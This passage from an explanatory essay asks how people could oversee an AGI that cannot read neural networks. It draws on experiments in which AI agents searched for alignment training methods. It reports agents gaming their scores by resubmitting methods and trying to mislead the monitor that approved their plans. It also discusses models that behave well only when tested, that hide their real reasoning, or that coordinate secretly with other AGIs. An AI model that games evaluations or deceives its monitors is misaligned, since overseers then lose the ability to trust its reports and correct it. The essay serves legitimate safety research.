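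Salib's argument is therefore convincing for an AI that has stable long-term goals, is free to refuse to build a successor, and doesn't expect anyone to replace it. Today's models don't clearly meet any of these conditions, and companies that want better models have little reason to build ones that do.

### Oversight without an AI interpreter

An AGI that finds neural networks opaque couldn't do the interpretability work that people find too hard, so it couldn't tell us whether a new model is safe, as some people hope AIs eventually will. At most it could provide partial checks, which might reveal a problem but couldn't rule out others.

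People would then depend more on testing what a model does. Chen and colleagues studied how far AIs can correct one another's behaviour in this way. They had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs) and following instructions hidden in a document. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each attempt trained a small model for about half an hour on one chip and then measured its behaviour on several benchmarks:

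share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would have an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero, so the agents couldn't succeed by ignoring the hardest benchmark.

The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for human researchers. The comparison favored the agents, whose score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The people had up to eight hours to propose a method and couldn't revise it after seeing the results.

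### Did the agents need to read the weights?

The agents didn't have to explain how a model worked, because the score depended only on its behaviour. But in the main run on sycophancy, 74% of their methods used activation steering, which pushes a model's internal activations in a chosen direction while it runs. The agents typically steered a copy of the model away from sycophancy and then trained the model to imitate that copy. For jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, they also edited a direction associated with refusing requests.

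Chen and colleagues repeated the sycophancy run with fewer methods allowed.

| Methods allowed | Best share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training on example answers | 4.5% |
| The same, plus comparing the model's outputs with those of a frozen copy | 18.7% |
| Any method, including steering | 26.4% |

So most of the improvement was possible without changing the activations, though each row is a single run on one small model. Steering probably accounts for much of the rest. It requires a useful direction but not an explanation of how the network computes it, so partial knowledge of a network can be enough to improve its behaviour.

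The experiment with Sonnet and Opus is closer to the situation of an AGI with a successor. Sonnet could only choose the training data, and it tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used about 2,400 examples and raised the alignment score of an early version of Opus to 65%, compared with 72% for the fully trained version that Anthropic released. A weaker model can therefore improve a slightly stronger one without reading its weights. However, the two models were very close in ability, and the early version of Opus had already had some alignment training.

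### What tests of behaviour can miss

A method can do well on a test without fixing the underlying problem. When the agents worked with only one benchmark for hidden instructions, their best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark, but it closed just 2% on a second benchmark and widened the gap by 12% on a third. On a benchmark of harmful requests, the methods with the highest scores often made the model refuse harmless requests as well, so the team had to add separate checks to reject those methods.

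Tests are also weak evidence about rare failures. If a model fails none of n independent tests, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. In two experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues audited each version with 548 conversations. A model that passed all of them could still fail about once in 180 conversations. This limit holds only if people use the model in ways that resemble the tests.

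A more serious problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. The team had an AI judge look for signs of this and rejected any method that increased them. The judge gave the lowest rating when it found no sign and the highest when the model said it was being tested. A model that recognised the test but gave no sign of it would therefore have received the lowest rating. Only evidence from inside the network could reveal such a model directly, and an AGI that can't read networks couldn't reliably provide that evidence.

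### Reading what a model writes down

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read this text without understanding the weights. The text helped Chen and colleagues catch cheating agents. Monitors read the records of all 1,601 attempts, including the written reasoning, and found cheating in 39. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, and one agent wrote that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In eight, the agent tried to mislead the monitor that approved its plans.

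Those 39 are only the cases that left a trace. The team says its agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, and an agent that tried harder might write innocent reasoning while doing something else. Written reasoning would also become less useful if models did more of their thinking in their activations, or if training penalized suspicious-looking text and so taught them to hide it. Chen and colleagues suggest training automated researchers to score well on tests of whether their reasoning reveals what they are doing. That could help, but the tests would have to catch reasoning that only looks honest.

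### Building systems that people can check

Another option is to build only systems that people can check, as engineers do with critical software. A program written in a language designed for proofs may be easy to verify, while an unknown file from the internet may be almost impossible to verify.

One proposal is to separate an AI's knowledge from its goals. An opaque network would predict the results of each possible action, and a short, readable formula would rank them, so people would need to check only the formula. Sceptics point out that systems built from readable rules have repeatedly lost to learned ones at tasks such as vision and language. Another problem is that a formula that ranks outcomes by how healthy people are, for example, has to rely on the network's concept of health, which nobody can read. Training a network with named concepts, as Guide Labs did, might reduce this problem,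 but someone would still have to check that each concept matches its name in unfamiliar situations.

People could also check what an opaque AGI produces instead of the AGI itself. Suppose it writes the control program for a lift, with a proof that the doors never open between floors. A small, simple program can check every step of the proof, so nobody has to trust or understand the AGI. The checker must be free of errors, since AI agents have already exploited a bug in a proof checker. The method also works only when people can say exactly what they want, and nobody can write down a precise condition for good medical advice or a wise policy.

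Chen and colleagues applied a looser version of this idea to training methods. Before each attempt, the agent had to write a short paper explaining its method, which it couldn't change after seeing the results. A monitor compared the paper with the code. This lets people read what an AI did to a model, though it doesn't show them what the model learned.

### An AGI that understands more than people do

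If an AGI *could* read networks, people would have to decide whether to believe its explanations. They could test many of them by removing the parts of the network that the AGI names, as Nanda and colleagues did with the addition network, and they could use an ordinary computer to check any proof it offers.

A claim that a network contains no hidden plan to deceive people is much harder to check, because it covers everything in the network. An AGI could give many true explanations and leave out the one that would reveal the plan. Chen and colleagues cite a warning that automated research is more dangerous when flawed human judgement, rather than a fixed test, decides whether the work is right. People would be relying on that kind of judgement when they read an explanation they couldn't have found themselves.

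People could ask a second AGI to check the first, preferably one trained separately. But two AGIs that can read each other's weights could also use Salib's method to coordinate, since each could confirm that the other would keep a secret agreement. People could instead hide known faults in some networks and see whether the AGI reports them. This would catch a careless AGI or one that always lied, but not one that could tell which faults people had planted and reported all of those and no others.
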